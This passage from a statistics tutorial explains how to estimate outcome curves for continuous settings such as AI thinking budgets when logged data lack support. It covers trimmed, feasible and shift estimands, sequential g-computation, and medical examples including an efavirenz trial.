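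The interpretation doesn't quite match the calculation either. If easy requests succeed 90% of the time and hard ones are assigned the 88% typical of a budget of 2, the overall average is 0.892. The weighted mean is 0.883 because it gives the hard requests less weight, not a different outcome. The difference is small here, but the interpretation describes a third quantity, distinct from those given by the formula and the algorithm.

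The medical motivation also carries over only in part. Biology may prevent a child from reaching a low concentration, so it makes sense not to estimate the outcome there. But an operator who has never given hard requests a budget of 2 can start doing so by changing the router. The outcome at that budget is meaningful, and the operator needs to know it before making the change. The medical argument is stronger when the analyst studies tokens consumed instead of the budget requested. In Kraishan's study, a ceiling of zero did not stop DeepSeek-R1 from thinking at length, so an operator may have no way to make it use only 100 tokens.

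An operator choosing a budget can therefore best use the weighted curve as a check alongside the standard curve, with the share of reweighted requests plotted underneath. Bao and Schomaker likewise advise reporting the weighted curve with overlap diagnostics and stating what it means where the density falls below the cutoff. The operator should not use the weighted curve to choose the budget.

### Settings missing from the whole log

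The density ratio has g(a) in its denominator, so the weighted curve is undefined where g(a) = 0. The method can handle a setting that some kinds of request never receive, as long as another kind does. If no request receives the setting, there are no logged outcomes to estimate even an association from. Schomaker and colleagues give the examples of negative concentrations and concentrations above 40 milligrams per litre, where neither the standard nor the weighted curve exists.

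This means we can't use the method to learn about a temperature of 0.3 from a log in which every conversation ran at 1.0, or about an effort level that a developer has just introduced.

Software may still print a number, because a fitted normal density stays above zero. In the invented log, the density at a budget of 15 is about 0.0000000016 per thousand tokens. Hard requests would have a density ratio of 2.5 and easy requests a ratio of almost zero, so the weighted mean would be 0.96, which is just the hard requests' fitted line extended to 15. The ratio of 2.5 looks unremarkable because both of its densities are tiny.

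The published algorithm guards against this by leaving the curve undefined wherever the estimated g(a) is at most c. With c = 0.01, the curve for the invented log would stop at a budget of about 9.3. But the sample code printed with the paper has no such check, and CICI by default treats only a density of exactly zero as zero. So an analyst should count the logged requests with budgets near a before plotting any estimate there.

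## Trimming, nearest supported settings and small shifts

The weighted curve is hard to use because it doesn't describe the result of any action an operator could take. Other estimands describe what happens when an operator gives a setting only to the requests that support it, moves the remaining requests to the nearest setting they support, or changes every request's setting by a small amount. To compare these options, we write μ(a, L) for E(Y | A = a, L), the success rate among requests with covariates L and setting a. A setting is supported for a request if it lies in that request's 95% highest-density region.

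### The trimmed curve

The trimmed curve is the average outcome at setting a among only those units for which a is supported:

m_trim(a) = E[μ(a, L) | a is supported for L]

The analyst predicts each request's outcome at setting a, as in g-computation, then averages the predictions over only the requests that support a. This requires consistency, exchangeability and at least some such requests.

In the invented log, only easy requests support a budget of 2, so the trimmed curve is 0.90 at that budget. Every request supports a budget of 4, where the curve equals the true value of 0.748. Only hard requests support a budget of 8, where the curve is 0.68.

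Each number is correct for the requests it covers. But the curve falls by 0.22 between budgets of 2 and 8 only because the population changes, since no request does worse at 8 than at 2. On a fine grid, the curve would drop from 0.90 to 0.73 at a budget of 3.06, where hard requests enter the average, and from 0.78 to 0.60 at 5.94, where easy requests leave it. Between these drops it rises. Above 8.94 the curve is undefined because no request supports those budgets.

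When a treatment has two levels, analysts trim by dropping people whose estimated chance of treatment is too close to 0 or 1, so everyone who remains could plausibly have received either option. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods under violations of the positivity*, stress that the estimate then applies to a subpopulation, not the whole population. They add that the threshold can be hard to choose when the analyst knows little about the population. Both sides of the two-level comparison still describe the same people, but trimming a curve drops different units at different settings, so its points describe different groups.

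We can restore overlap by comparing two settings at a time and keeping only the requests that support both. Only the hard requests support budgets of both 4 and 8, and their success rate rises from 0.52 to 0.68. Only the easy requests support both 2 and 4, and their success rate stays at 0.90. No request supports both 2 and 8, so we can't make a trimmed comparison between them. An analyst who reports a trimmed comparison should also describe the requests that remain, since the gain of 0.16 was estimated for hard requests, not for all traffic.

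### The feasible curve

The feasible curve keeps everyone in the average. Each unit gets setting a if a is supported and otherwise its nearest supported setting, which we write d(a, L):

m_feas(a) = E[μ(d(a, L), L)]

The calculation adds two steps to g-computation. After estimating the density g(a | L), the analyst finds the supported settings for each request and replaces an unsupported target setting with the nearest supported one. The outcome model then predicts success at the replacement setting.

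At a target of 2, easy requests get a budget of 2 and succeed 90% of the time. Hard requests get 3.06, their lowest supported budget, and succeed 48.2% of the time. The average success rate is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.482 = 0.733. At a target of 8, hard requests get 8 and easy ones get 5.94, which doesn't change the easy requests' success rate.

| Target budget (thousand tokens) | True average if every request had this budget | Trimmed curve | Share of requests kept by trimming | Feasible curve | Average budget under the feasible rule |
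|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.90 | 60% | 0.733 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 100% | 0.748 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 0.812 | 0.68 | 40% | 0.812 | 6.76 |

Each point on the feasible curve corresponds to a rule that a router could follow. For example, 0.733 is the success rate if the router aims for 2,000 tokens but gives every hard request at least 3,060. The log contains enough similar cases to estimate that rate without extrapolating.

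The horizontal axis, however, shows the target budget, not the budget that requests receive. At a target of 8,000 tokens, the average budget is only 6,760, so an operator who used the target to estimate the policy's cost would overestimate it by 18%. The plot should also show the average budget that requests receive.

### The flat ends

The feasible curve is flat at 0.733 for every target below 3.06, because hard requests stay at 3.06 however low the target goes. The true curve falls over the same range, to 0.54 at a budget of 1.8, so an operator relying on the feasible curve might wrongly conclude that budgets can shrink to almost nothing without further harm. The feasible curve is also flat, at 0.827, for every target above 8.94, while the true curve keeps rising and reaches 0.876 at a budget of 12.

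Both flat stretches come from the rule for replacing unsupported targets. They would appear whether the true response levels off, keeps climbing or falls sharply, so they are not evidence of a plateau. In a real log with many covariates, requests would reach their limits of support at different targets, so the curve would bend gradually, much as it would if extra thinking had diminishing returns.

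The curve also depends on the chosen share of probability. With 90% regions, hard requests aimed at 2 would move to 3.53, and the feasible value would be 0.741. With 99% regions, they would move only to 2.14, well into the range where the model runs out of tokens, and the value would be 0.594. An outcome model that extended the straight line below 3 would estimate that value as 0.718. Raising the share therefore brings the target closer to the original question but makes the estimate rely on extrapolation again.

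The problem is more extreme when a setting has a popular default. If the default is the only value in the 95% region, the feasible rule moves every request to it, whatever the target, so the curve is flat.

### Evidence from simulations

Bao and Schomaker compared standard, trimmed and feasible estimates in three simulations, each with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 units. They measured each estimate's error against its own target, so a small error for the feasible estimate doesn't mean it is close to the standard curve. In the invented log, a feasible estimate that matches its target exactly at a budget of 2 is 0.733, which is further from the true value of 0.572 than the 0.716 from ordinary g-computation.

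The first simulation used straight-line, logarithmic and sine-wave outcomes. When the fitted model had the wrong shape, feasible estimates had smaller errors than standard ones at extreme doses. For the sine wave at a dose of 25, the straight-line fit misses the standard curve by 4 but, by our calculation, would miss the feasible curve by only 0.3. The feasible curve at that target is about 18.7, which is the average outcome when units receive doses near 18, whereas giving everyone a dose of 25 would produce 21.5.

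Trimmed estimates varied widely in the same simulation and had substantial errors even when the true relationship was a straight line. One likely reason is that trimming leaves few units at the extremes. We calculate that only about two of the 1,000 units in a typical dataset support a dose of 20.

The second simulation had a yes-or-no covariate that moved the center of the dose distribution from 10 to 15. The outcome was linear, and the model was correctly specified. Bao and Schomaker ran one version with positivity violations and one without. In the version with violations, extreme doses were unsupported for about half of the units, and errors were larger for all three estimands. Feasible estimates had smaller errors than standard ones in both versions, while trimmed estimates did well at some doses and were unstable at others. Since the model was correct, these differences mostly reflect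 random error, so the feasible rule can help even where extrapolation would have worked.

The third simulation was modelled on the efavirenz data, with several covariates and a yes-or-no outcome. The simulated concentrations never fell below about 0.2 milligrams per litre. At concentrations near zero, the standard curve rose steeply, the trimmed curve ended because no units remained, and the feasible curve had no extreme values. Feasible estimates again had the smallest errors where support was poor.

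Uncertainty is harder to measure than in ordinary g-computation, because the data determine the estimand as well as the estimate. A slightly different sample gives slightly different supported regions, which can change the setting a request is moved to. Each bootstrap round should therefore re-estimate the density too. In the first simulation, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time where support was good, and less reliably elsewhere. Using separate parts of the data to find the supported regions and to estimate the outcomes made little difference. Bao and Schomaker offer no doubly robust version, so a wrong outcome model can still bias the curve inside the supported range.

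### The CHAPAS-3 trial

The real data behind this work come from CHAPAS-3, a randomized trial that enrolled children with HIV, aged one month to 13 years, in Zambia and Uganda. It compared tablets of abacavir, zidovudine and stavudine. Some children also took efavirenz. The trial did not randomize the concentration of efavirenz in their blood, which varies with metabolism and with whether a child takes the tablets. A study of concentration is therefore observational and has to adjust for confounders.

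Schomaker and colleagues had followed concentrations over 84 weeks. Bao and Schomaker analyzed only week 36, using the 83 of 125 children on efavirenz who had complete data at that point. The outcome was viral failure, defined as more than 100 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood. The setting was the efavirenz concentration 12 hours after a dose, with targets from 0 to 6 milligrams per litre.

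The feasible and standard curves were similar between about 1 and 3.5 milligrams per litre, where nearly all children had support. They differed outside that range, and the trimmed curve became unstable where many children lacked support. Nobody knows the true curve for these children, so the analysis can't show which estimate is closest to it, but it does show how much the answer depends on the choice of estimand. That choice matters little to a doctor who wants a target of 2 milligrams per litre, but it matters to one who wants to know about 0.5.

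The feasible curve suits this problem well, because moving a child to the nearest attainable concentration resembles what a doctor could do. A router's limit at 3.06 only reflects past practice, and the feasible curve doesn't show what would happen to hard requests below that limit.

### Shifting each setting from where it was

Operators often want to know something more modest, such as what would happen if every thinking budget were 500 tokens larger. A shift intervention is a change defined relative to the setting each unit actually had. If the shift is δ, the estimand is

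E[μ(A + δ, L)],

and subtracting the current average outcome gives the effect of the change.

Haneuse and Rotnitzky developed this approach in *Estimation of the effect of interventions that modify the received treatment* (2013) to study how operating time affects complications in lung cancer surgery. A dose-response curve would compare outcomes if every operation lasted the same time, such as 100 minutes, but no real measure would lengthen a 50-minute operation while shortening a 120-minute one. It is easier to imagine shortening each operation by five minutes, for example through faster stitching. They call such a rule a modified treatment policy. The change can depend on the covariates as well as the original treatment.

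They point out that nobody can run a trial of such a policy for surgery, because one would need to know how long an operation was going to last before shortening it. A router doesn't have this problem. It can compute its usual budget, add 500 tokens and pass on the sum, so an operator can test the estimate on live traffic. But if the setting is the number of tokens consumed, the problem remains, because nobody knows in advance how many a model will use. When users choose the setting, the service can raise it automatically, but users who find that high effort has become slower may start choosing medium.

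### Why a small shift needs less support

Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues (2023) state the positivity condition in *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies*. If a unit with a given history can have exposure a, a unit with the same history must also be able to have the exposure that the policy would assign in place of a. If the policy raises the budget by 0.5, hard requests with a budget of 6 require data on hard requests at 6.5, but not at 2. Exchangeability is also less demanding, because it has to hold only between similar requests at a and at a + 0.5.

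Shifting every request's budget by the same amount usually fails at the edge of the logged range. Suppose the router never gives a hard request a budget below 3. Lowering every budget by 0.5 would move a hard request from 3.2 to 2.7, where the log has no hard requests. Hoffman and colleagues recommend shifting only the units that would stay within the range. For example, the rule could lower a hard request's budget by 0.5 if that budget is at least 3.5 and otherwise leave it unchanged.

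Large shifts lose the advantage. For the invented log, we can calculate how many requests end up outside their 95% region and how large the effective sample size is when we reweight 10,000 logged requests to represent the shifted ones:

| Increase in every budget (thousand tokens) | Requests moved outside their 95% region | Effective sample size | True gain in average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | about 8,950 | 0.009 |
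| 1.5 | 17% | about 3,680 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 52% | about 180 | 0.050 |

Even without a shift, 5% of requests lie outside their region by definition, so an increase of 0.5 moves almost no additional requests outside. The effective sample size of 8,950 is also much larger than the 1,550 for estimating the curve at a budget of 4, because every request contributes to the shift estimate.

For the smallest shift, the fitted lines give a gain of 0.02 for each hard request and none for easy ones, or 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 overall. The true gain is slightly higher, about 0.009, because a few hard requests have budgets below 3, where 500 extra tokens help far more than the line predicts. Since easy requests gain nothing, raising only the hard requests' budgets would achieve the same gain with 40% of the extra tokens.

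This result doesn't apply to other changes. From the fact that 500 extra tokens add 0.009, the operator can't work out what a uniform budget of 8 would do or whether a cut of 3,000 tokens would be safe.

### Density ratios from a classifier

Reweighting for a shift requires the density ratio r(a, L) = g(a − δ | L) / g(a | L), which compares how common the setting a would be after the shift with how common it is now. For a hard request with a budget of 8 and a shift of 0.5, the ratio is 1.48. The inverse-density weight for a hard request with a budget of 2 was 17.2.

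One could estimate both densities and divide, but good methods for estimating a density with many covariates are scarce. Good classifiers are plentiful. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies*, therefore turn the task into classification:

1. Copy every request, so that a log of 10,000 becomes 20,000 rows.
2. Leave the logged budget in the first copy and label it 0. Add 0.5 to the budget in the second copy and label it 1.
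3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the budget and the covariates.
4. Convert its predicted probability u into the ratio u / (1 − u).

Among hard requests with a budget of 8 in the enlarged dataset, 59.6% of rows are shifted copies. A good classifier would predict 0.596, and 0.596 / 0.404 gives the ratio of 1.48. Both copies of a request must stay in the same part of the data during cross-validation, because they are not independent.

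This approach could be especially useful for AI logs, where the covariates may include an embedding of the prompt. But it can't make up for missing support. If the prompt fully determines the budget, the classifier can separate the two copies perfectly and the ratios become useless.

### Doubly robust estimates of a shift

For a single change of setting, the doubly robust estimate is the average over all requests of

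μ̂(A + δ, L) + r̂(A, L) × [Y − μ̂(A, L)].

As in the doubly robust curve, the second term corrects the g-computation prediction, and only one of the two models has to be right. Here the correction gives more weight to errors at settings that the shift would make more common. On the invented log, it would recover the 0.001 that the straight lines miss.

A shift spreads requests over the whole range of settings, so estimating its effect doesn't require the shrinking window that slows dose-response curve estimates. The estimate's error can therefore shrink at the root-n rate, even with flexible machine-learning models, if the product of the models' two errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). With 10,000 requests from the invented log, we calculate a 95% interval of roughly 0.006 to 0.012 for the gain.

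Some policies that look like shifts lose this advantage. Suppose an operator wants to cut every budget above 6 to exactly 6. Díaz and colleagues explain that this requires estimating the effect of one exact value of a continuous setting, which again means using the window and accepting the slower rate. The feasible rule also moves requests to exact values, at the edges of their regions.

Their medical example shows how much the choice of estimator can matter. They studied 10,044 intensive-care patients on ventilators and asked how 14-day survival would change if the P/F ratio, a measure of blood oxygen, were 50 units higher on each day that it was below 300. One robust estimator gave a gain of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 3.0), and another gave 0.9 points (−0.6 to 2.4). G-computation gave 1.4 points. Weighting alone gave 22 points, because it multiplied each patient's density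 ratios over 14 days and the products varied enormously. So a shift that is modest on each occasion can still produce unstable weights when it is repeated.

Applying shifts to a router's logs is still a proposal. The operator can check it easily by making the small change for a random share of requests and comparing the result with the estimate.

### Software

CICI is one of two R packages that cover these estimands. Its function `feasible()` estimates the density, finds each unit's supported settings, and returns the non-overlap ratio and the setting each unit would get for every target. Passing those settings to `gformula()` produces the feasible curve. Averaging predictions only over units whose assigned setting equals the target gives the trimmed curve. Because `gformula()` accepts a separate value for each unit, it can also estimate a shift by g-computation, but without the doubly robust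 correction.

According to Schomaker's manual, the function evaluates densities on a grid with a default spacing of 0.5. That is reasonable for budgets measured in thousands of tokens, but for budgets measured in single tokens it would create 20,000 grid points between 0 and 10,000. The function also finds the nearest supported setting by counting grid points, which are closer together where the log has more data. If a router uses budgets near 2 and near 8 but none in between, the supported setting the fewest grid points away may not be the closest budget.

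The lmtp package, which Díaz and colleagues wrote for their methods, estimates the average outcome under a policy. The analyst supplies the policy as a function that takes each unit's logged setting and covariates and returns a new setting. The package offers g-computation, weighting and two robust estimators, and handles settings that change over time.

### Matching the estimand to the decision

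Changing a default affects only the requests that keep it, so the average should cover only those requests. A per-request policy rarely matches any of the named curves exactly. If the policy assigns setting d(L) to a request with covariates L, the analyst can estimate the policy's average outcome directly as E[μ(d(L), L)], provided the log supports each setting the policy would assign.

| Decision | Estimand to use | What to check |
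|---|---|---|
| Change a default to one new value | Standard curve for the affected requests, or the feasible curve if the operator will allow exceptions | Whether the non-overlap ratio at the new value is near zero; if it isn't, the standard curve relies on extrapolation |
| Set a policy for each request | Average outcome under that exact policy | Whether each kind of request has enough logged cases at its assigned setting |
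| Make a small adjustment to current settings | Shift intervention | How many requests the shift moves outside their supported range |
| Understand how the setting affects outcomes | Separate curves for each kind of request within its supported range, or a trimmed comparison of two settings | Whether the same requests appear at every setting compared |

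## Settings that change during a conversation or agent run

The estimates so far treat each request as separate, with one setting, but the setting can change at every turn of a conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), which describes a platform for testing routers that choose a model at each turn, reports that 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn.

If the first answer is poor, the router or the user may raise the thinking budget for the second. The poor answer then confounds the effect of the second budget, because it leads to a higher budget and also makes the user less likely to end up satisfied. But the answer may have been poor because the first budget was too low, so it is also an effect of the setting. Statisticians call this "time-varying confounding affected by earlier treatment".

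Early choices can change most of what follows. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) had a coding agent work on real software bugs and switched its model 30% of the way through. After a switch to the larger model, the agent's next action differed from the original run 74% of the time, compared with 35% when the same model continued. After a switch to the smaller model, the figures were 77% and 6%. The models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the experiment shows how quickly runs diverge but provides little evidence about success.

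### A two-turn example

Suppose that every conversation has two turns and every budget is either 4 or 8 thousand tokens. The router chooses the first budget by tossing a coin. The first answer is good 50% of the time at a budget of 4 and 80% of the time at 8. After a good answer, the router gives the second turn a budget of 8 with probability 0.2. After a poor answer, that probability is 0.8. The outcome Y is whether the task is solved by the end:

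| First answer | Success with a second budget of 4 | Success with a second budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Poor | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The first budget affects the outcome only through the first answer. If both budgets were 4, the success rate would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. If both were 8, it would be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80. Raising both budgets from 4 to 8 therefore adds 0.25 to the success rate.

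An analyst who ignores the quality of the first answer gets the sign of the budget's effect wrong. Among conversations logged with two budgets of 8, 50% had a poor first answer and 65% succeeded. Among those logged with two budgets of 4, 20% had a poor first answer and 70% succeeded. Higher budgets therefore appear to lower the success rate by 5 percentage points.

Including the first answer in a single regression corrects the second budget's coefficient to 0.10. But the first budget's coefficient is zero, because the first budget makes no difference once we hold the first answer constant. The regression therefore gives a total gain of 0.10 and leaves out the 0.15 that comes from better first answers.

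The regression can also give a wrong estimate if the log doesn't record how hard each task is. A task that gets a poor answer despite a budget of 8 is probably harder than one that gets a poor answer at 4. Among conversations with poor first answers, a large first budget would therefore seem harmful, even though a coin toss determined its size.

### Sequential g-computation

The solution is to adjust for the first answer when estimating the second budget's effect, then average over the first answers that the chosen first budget would produce. Let L₁ be the covariates before the first setting A₁, and let L₂ be what the log records between A₁ and the second setting A₂, including the quality of the first answer. The estimand is E(Y^(a₁,a₂)), the average outcome if every conversation had settings a₁ and a₂. We can derive it from logged quantities in five steps:

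1. Split the average by L₁: E[E(Y^(a₁,a₂) | L₁)]. This is arithmetic.
2. Look only at conversations with A₁ = a₁. Exchangeability at the first turn allows this.
3. Within those conversations, split the average again by L₂. This is also arithmetic.
4. Look only at conversations with A₂ = a₂. This requires exchangeability at the second turn, given everything logged before A₂.
5. Replace the potential outcome with the logged outcome, by consistency.

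The result is a set of nested expectations:

E(Y^(a₁,a₂)) = E[ E( E(Y | L₁, A₁ = a₁, L₂, A₂ = a₂) | L₁, A₁ = a₁ ) ]

We calculate it from the inside out, so we start at the last turn. For two budgets of 8:

1. Fit a model of the final outcome using both budgets and all the covariates. Set both budgets to 8 and predict. The prediction is 0.90 for conversations with a good first answer and 0.40 for the others.
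2. Fit a second model that predicts those predictions from A₁ and L₁ alone. At a first budget of 8, 80% of first answers are good, so the second model gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80.
3. Average over L₁. All conversations are alike at the start of this example, so the answer is 0.80.

The same steps give 0.55 for two budgets of 4, and the difference is the correct 0.25. Each extra turn in a conversation requires one more model.

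An unrecorded factor, such as task difficulty, can affect both the first answer and the outcome without violating exchangeability, as long as it doesn't also influence the settings directly. If users raise the budget for reasons the log doesn't record, exchangeability can fail at every turn where they do.

A parametric version models how the covariates change over time and then simulates conversations. For AI logs, that would mean modeling what users write after each answer. The sequential version only requires predicting average outcomes, which is easier when the covariates include text.

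The estimate includes any effect the settings have on what users ask next. Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example with two models that draft emails. The better model does at least as well on both routine and difficult requests, but its excellent first drafts encourage users to try harder tasks. Averaged over two turns, it succeeds 81.1% of the time, compared with 86.65% for the weaker model. Li calls this difference an induced-distribution effect, and contrasts it with a common-distribution effect, which compares the models on the same requests. Sequential g-computation estimates the induced-distribution effect. If success per turn seems to fall at higher budgets, the operator should therefore check whether users have started asking harder questions.

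### Support at every turn

Positivity now has to hold at each turn. Let H_t be everything logged before the setting at turn t is chosen, including earlier settings. For a target sequence a₁, a₂, …, we need g(a_t | H_t) > 0 for every history that can occur in conversations that have followed the target so far.

Suppose the target setting is supported for 80% of histories at each turn, independently of the other turns. Keeping that setting constant throughout a five-turn conversation is then supported for only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of conversations.

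The independence assumption matters a lot, because the share of conversations with support throughout would be 80% if the same 20% lacked it at every turn, but zero if a different 20% lacked it at each turn. *Treatment persistence drives estimator performance in longitudinal causal inference* (2026) reports simulations in which how strongly units tended to stay on the same treatment had a large effect on both the support for sustained treatment and the behavior of the estimators. A router that keeps the same budget throughout a conversation will therefore provide more data on constant budgets than one that chooses again at every turn.

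Even with support at every turn, very few conversations may follow the whole sequence. In the earlier one-turn log, about 17% of requests had budgets within 500 tokens of 4,000. If the router drew a fresh budget from the same distributions at each of five turns, and each conversation stayed either easy or hard, about three in 10,000 conversations would stay in that range throughout. Nearly all of those would be easy. Sequential g-computation can still give an estimate, because it also fits each model to conversations that followed other sequences, but the estimate depends heavily on those models.

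Agent runs can be much longer. Gonuguntla notes that weighting methods multiply together one ratio per step, so the effective sample size collapses over a 50-step run. Frauen and colleagues also say that evaluating agents from logs requires methods that handle confounding over time and limited support.

### Weights for repeated settings

Schomaker and colleagues designed their weighted curve for repeated settings. At the first turn, the weights are those of the one-time curve. At each later turn, the weight for a target setting a_t is:

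- 1, if g(a_t | H_t) is above the cutoff c;
- otherwise, g(a_t | H_t) / g(a_t | a_{t−1}, H_{t−1}).

The denominator is the density of the setting given the history up to and including the previous setting, so it leaves out anything that has happened since, such as a poor answer. If the denominator is also at or below c, the fallback is to drop another turn of history from it, then another if necessary, until only the overall density g(a_t) remains.

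A child who takes efavirenz regularly could have a concentration of 3 milligrams per litre at three visits but is unlikely to drop to zero at the fourth. For the sequence 3, 3, 3, 0, that child's weight would be 1 at the first three visits and the density ratio at the fourth, so the estimand changes only where support is missing. Using the density ratio at every turn for every unit would give the plain association, which is 0.70 for two budgets of 4 in our example.

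The algorithm works backwards, like sequential g-computation:

1. At the last turn, estimate the two densities and calculate each unit's weight for the target setting.
2. Multiply the outcome by the weight, and fit a model of the product using the full history.
3. Set all the settings to their targets and predict.
4. Move back one turn and repeat steps 1 to 3, with the predictions in place of the outcome.
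5. At the first turn, fit the model to the predictions without weighting them, predict at the target, and take the weighted mean using the first turn's weights.
6. Repeat for the other sequences, and bootstrap everything to get intervals.

The weighted outcomes are often skewed, so Schomaker and colleagues recommend fitting the models in step 2 with a super learner, which combines several prediction methods.

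The algorithm divides by the sum of the weights only at the first turn, which can cause trouble at later turns. Suppose our router always raises the budget to 8 after a poor first answer. Half of the conversations that start at 4 then cannot get a second budget of 4, so they get a weight of zero, and the estimate for two budgets of 4 is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40. The missing weight counts as failure, as it did in the one-turn formula. Dividing by the average weight at the second turn, 0.5, would give 0.80, which is the actual success rate of the conversations that remain. An analyst should check the average weight at every turn.

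### Simulations and the 84-week analysis

Schomaker and colleagues ran three simulations, each 1,000 times. In all of them, the target was a setting held constant over time.

The first simulation had three time points, 10,000 units, and outcomes that depended linearly on the settings and covariates. Ordinary g-computation was approximately unbiased at every setting, including those with poor support. This matches the earlier straight-line results for single settings.

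In the second, units could have an event or drop out at any of five time points. Even with the correct models, g-computation needed at least 10,000 units to be approximately unbiased across the whole range of settings at the fifth time point.

The third imitated the efavirenz data, with 1,000 children, five visits and concentrations from 0 to 10 milligrams per litre. G-computation was approximately unbiased where support was reasonable but substantially biased at concentrations near zero, where support was poorest.

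They also tested the weighted estimator in the first and third simulations. With c = 1, it recovered the plain association well at the first time point but was somewhat biased at later ones where support was low. At cutoffs of 0.001 and 0.01, which an analyst would normally use, they compared the weighted curves with the other estimates but not with their own true values, so the simulations don't show how accurate the estimator is at those cutoffs.

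The analysis of real data used visits at weeks 0, 6, 36, 48, 60 and 84 of the CHAPAS-3 trial to estimate the probability of viral failure at week 84 if every child had kept the same efavirenz concentration throughout. Confounding could build up over time because high concentrations can cause nightmares, which may lead a child to skip tablets. Skipping tablets lowers later concentrations and can also affect the child's health in other ways.

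The probability of failure fell steeply as the concentration rose from 0 to 2 milligrams per litre. The fall was steeper with parametric g-computation than with the sequential version, so the choice of method mattered most where data were scarce. At 1 milligram per litre, the lowest concentration doctors were advised to aim for, ordinary g-computation still gave a high probability of failure.

However, the analysis left out how regularly children took their tablets, which Schomaker and colleagues had identified as a confounder, because too many of those measurements were missing. It also had only 58 complete cases. It is therefore better evidence that the method can run on real data than that its curve is right.

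### When some conversations can't follow the sequence

Two papers from 2025 offer other ways to handle impossible sequences. Both cover only treatments with two levels, so they would suit a choice between two budgets but not a continuous setting.

*Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (McClean, Levis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that moves units toward a target treatment sequence. If a unit would have received the target treatment anyway, the rule doesn't change its treatment. Otherwise, the rule switches the unit to the target with a probability that depends on the unit's history. The analyst sets this probability to zero where the target is impossible, so the estimate doesn't require positivity.

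If the router always gives a budget of 8 after a poor first answer and the target is two budgets of 4, the flip rule gives every conversation 4 at the first turn. At the second turn, it gives 4 after a good answer and leaves the budget at 8 after a poor one. The success rate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60. This differs from the 0.55 for two budgets of 4, but it is the result of a policy the router could follow.

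The difference between two flip rules is harder to interpret. If the target is two budgets of 8, the rule can give every conversation those budgets, and success is 0.80. The gain over the first rule is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the original question, because the conversations with poor first answers had a second budget of 8 under both rules. Earlier flips also change the histories that determine later flips. Flip effects can therefore be nonzero even when the two target sequences would lead to identical outcomes.

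In *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, McClean and Díaz (2025) avoid this by keeping the original contrast and changing which units it covers. They weight each unit's difference in outcomes between two sequences by how feasible both sequences would be for that unit at every time point. With trimming weights, for example, a conversation counts only if it could follow both sequences to the end. If the two sequences lead to the same outcome for every unit, the weighted effect is zero.

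But the weights depend on how the same conversation would develop under each sequence, and nobody can observe both, so no router could apply the weighting and no experiment could test the result. The method also needs a stronger exchangeability assumption, which covers the causes that each treatment shares with later treatments as well as those it shares with later covariates.

It can also fail silently. If the two sequences never lead to the same covariates, every unit gets zero weight and the estimate is zero, whatever the true effect. This could easily happen with AI logs, for example if L₂ includes the exact text of the first answer and budgets of 4 and 8 never produce the same text. Replacing the text with a summary, such as whether the answer was good, would avoid this, provided the summary captures everything that affects both the next setting and the outcome.

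Both papers used data on 545 American workers to compare always belonging to a union with never belonging to one from 1980 to 1983. The flip rules gave a difference of 0.059 in the log of the 1983 wage (95% interval 0.019 to 0.098), or about 6%. The cross-world weights gave 0.216 (0.046 to 0.387). The intervals overlap, so chance could explain some of the gap, but the two methods also estimate different effects. The flip estimate is the better choice for an operator who wants to know what a new routing rule would do.

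### A health coach's logs

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) shows these problems in a real AI log. Seven students used a chatbot that could search the web, run code on their health data and send emails. The log had 350 turns across 23 sessions, and the students rated 280 of those turns. Ozolcer and Bae used weighting to estimate what would happen if the chatbot always used a tool or never did.

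On a score that combined user ratings with how well the tools worked, always using a tool did best, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). But the ranking depended on how the score weighted its parts. Never using a tool did better on estimated satisfaction and on an unweighted score that left out user ratings. The results also varied by type of user, and always using a tool appeared to do worse on both measures for those with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. However, there were only seven students across four groups, an average of fewer than two per group.

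The weights were also uncertain because the system hadn't logged the probability of each choice, so Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate it afterwards. For tool use, their estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 0.16 on average.

They present their results as estimates for single turns and "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". Their method estimates how a different choice at one turn would change that turn's reward, in the situations that arose in the logs. It adjusts for the conversation so far, including whether recent tools worked. But a chatbot that used a tool at every turn would create different conversations, so the log's mix of situations would no longer apply.

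Estimating the value of the whole policy by weighting would require sessions that used a tool at every turn. The sessions averaged about 15 turns, and tool use peaked at 70% between turns 5 and 10. Even if the chatbot had used a tool with probability 0.7 at every turn, independently of the others, only about one 15-turn session in 210 would have used one every time, and the log had 23 sessions.

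## Safety-training strength, where each model is one observation

A router can vary the thinking budget from one request to the next, but developers set the amount of safety training before they release a model, so every conversation with that model has the same value. A million logged conversations with one model therefore give only one point on the curve of failures against safety training. The sample size for the curve is the number of independently trained models.

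Suppose we test 20 models on 50,000 prompts each. About 10% of the answers are failures, and the models' true failure rates differ by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for reasons we can't explain. If we treated the million prompts as independent, the standard error of the average failure rate would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000,000), or 0.03 points. But all 50,000 answers from one model share whatever makes that model unusual, so the standard error is about 5/√20 = 1.1 points. That is 37 times as large, and about what we would get from 720 independent prompts.

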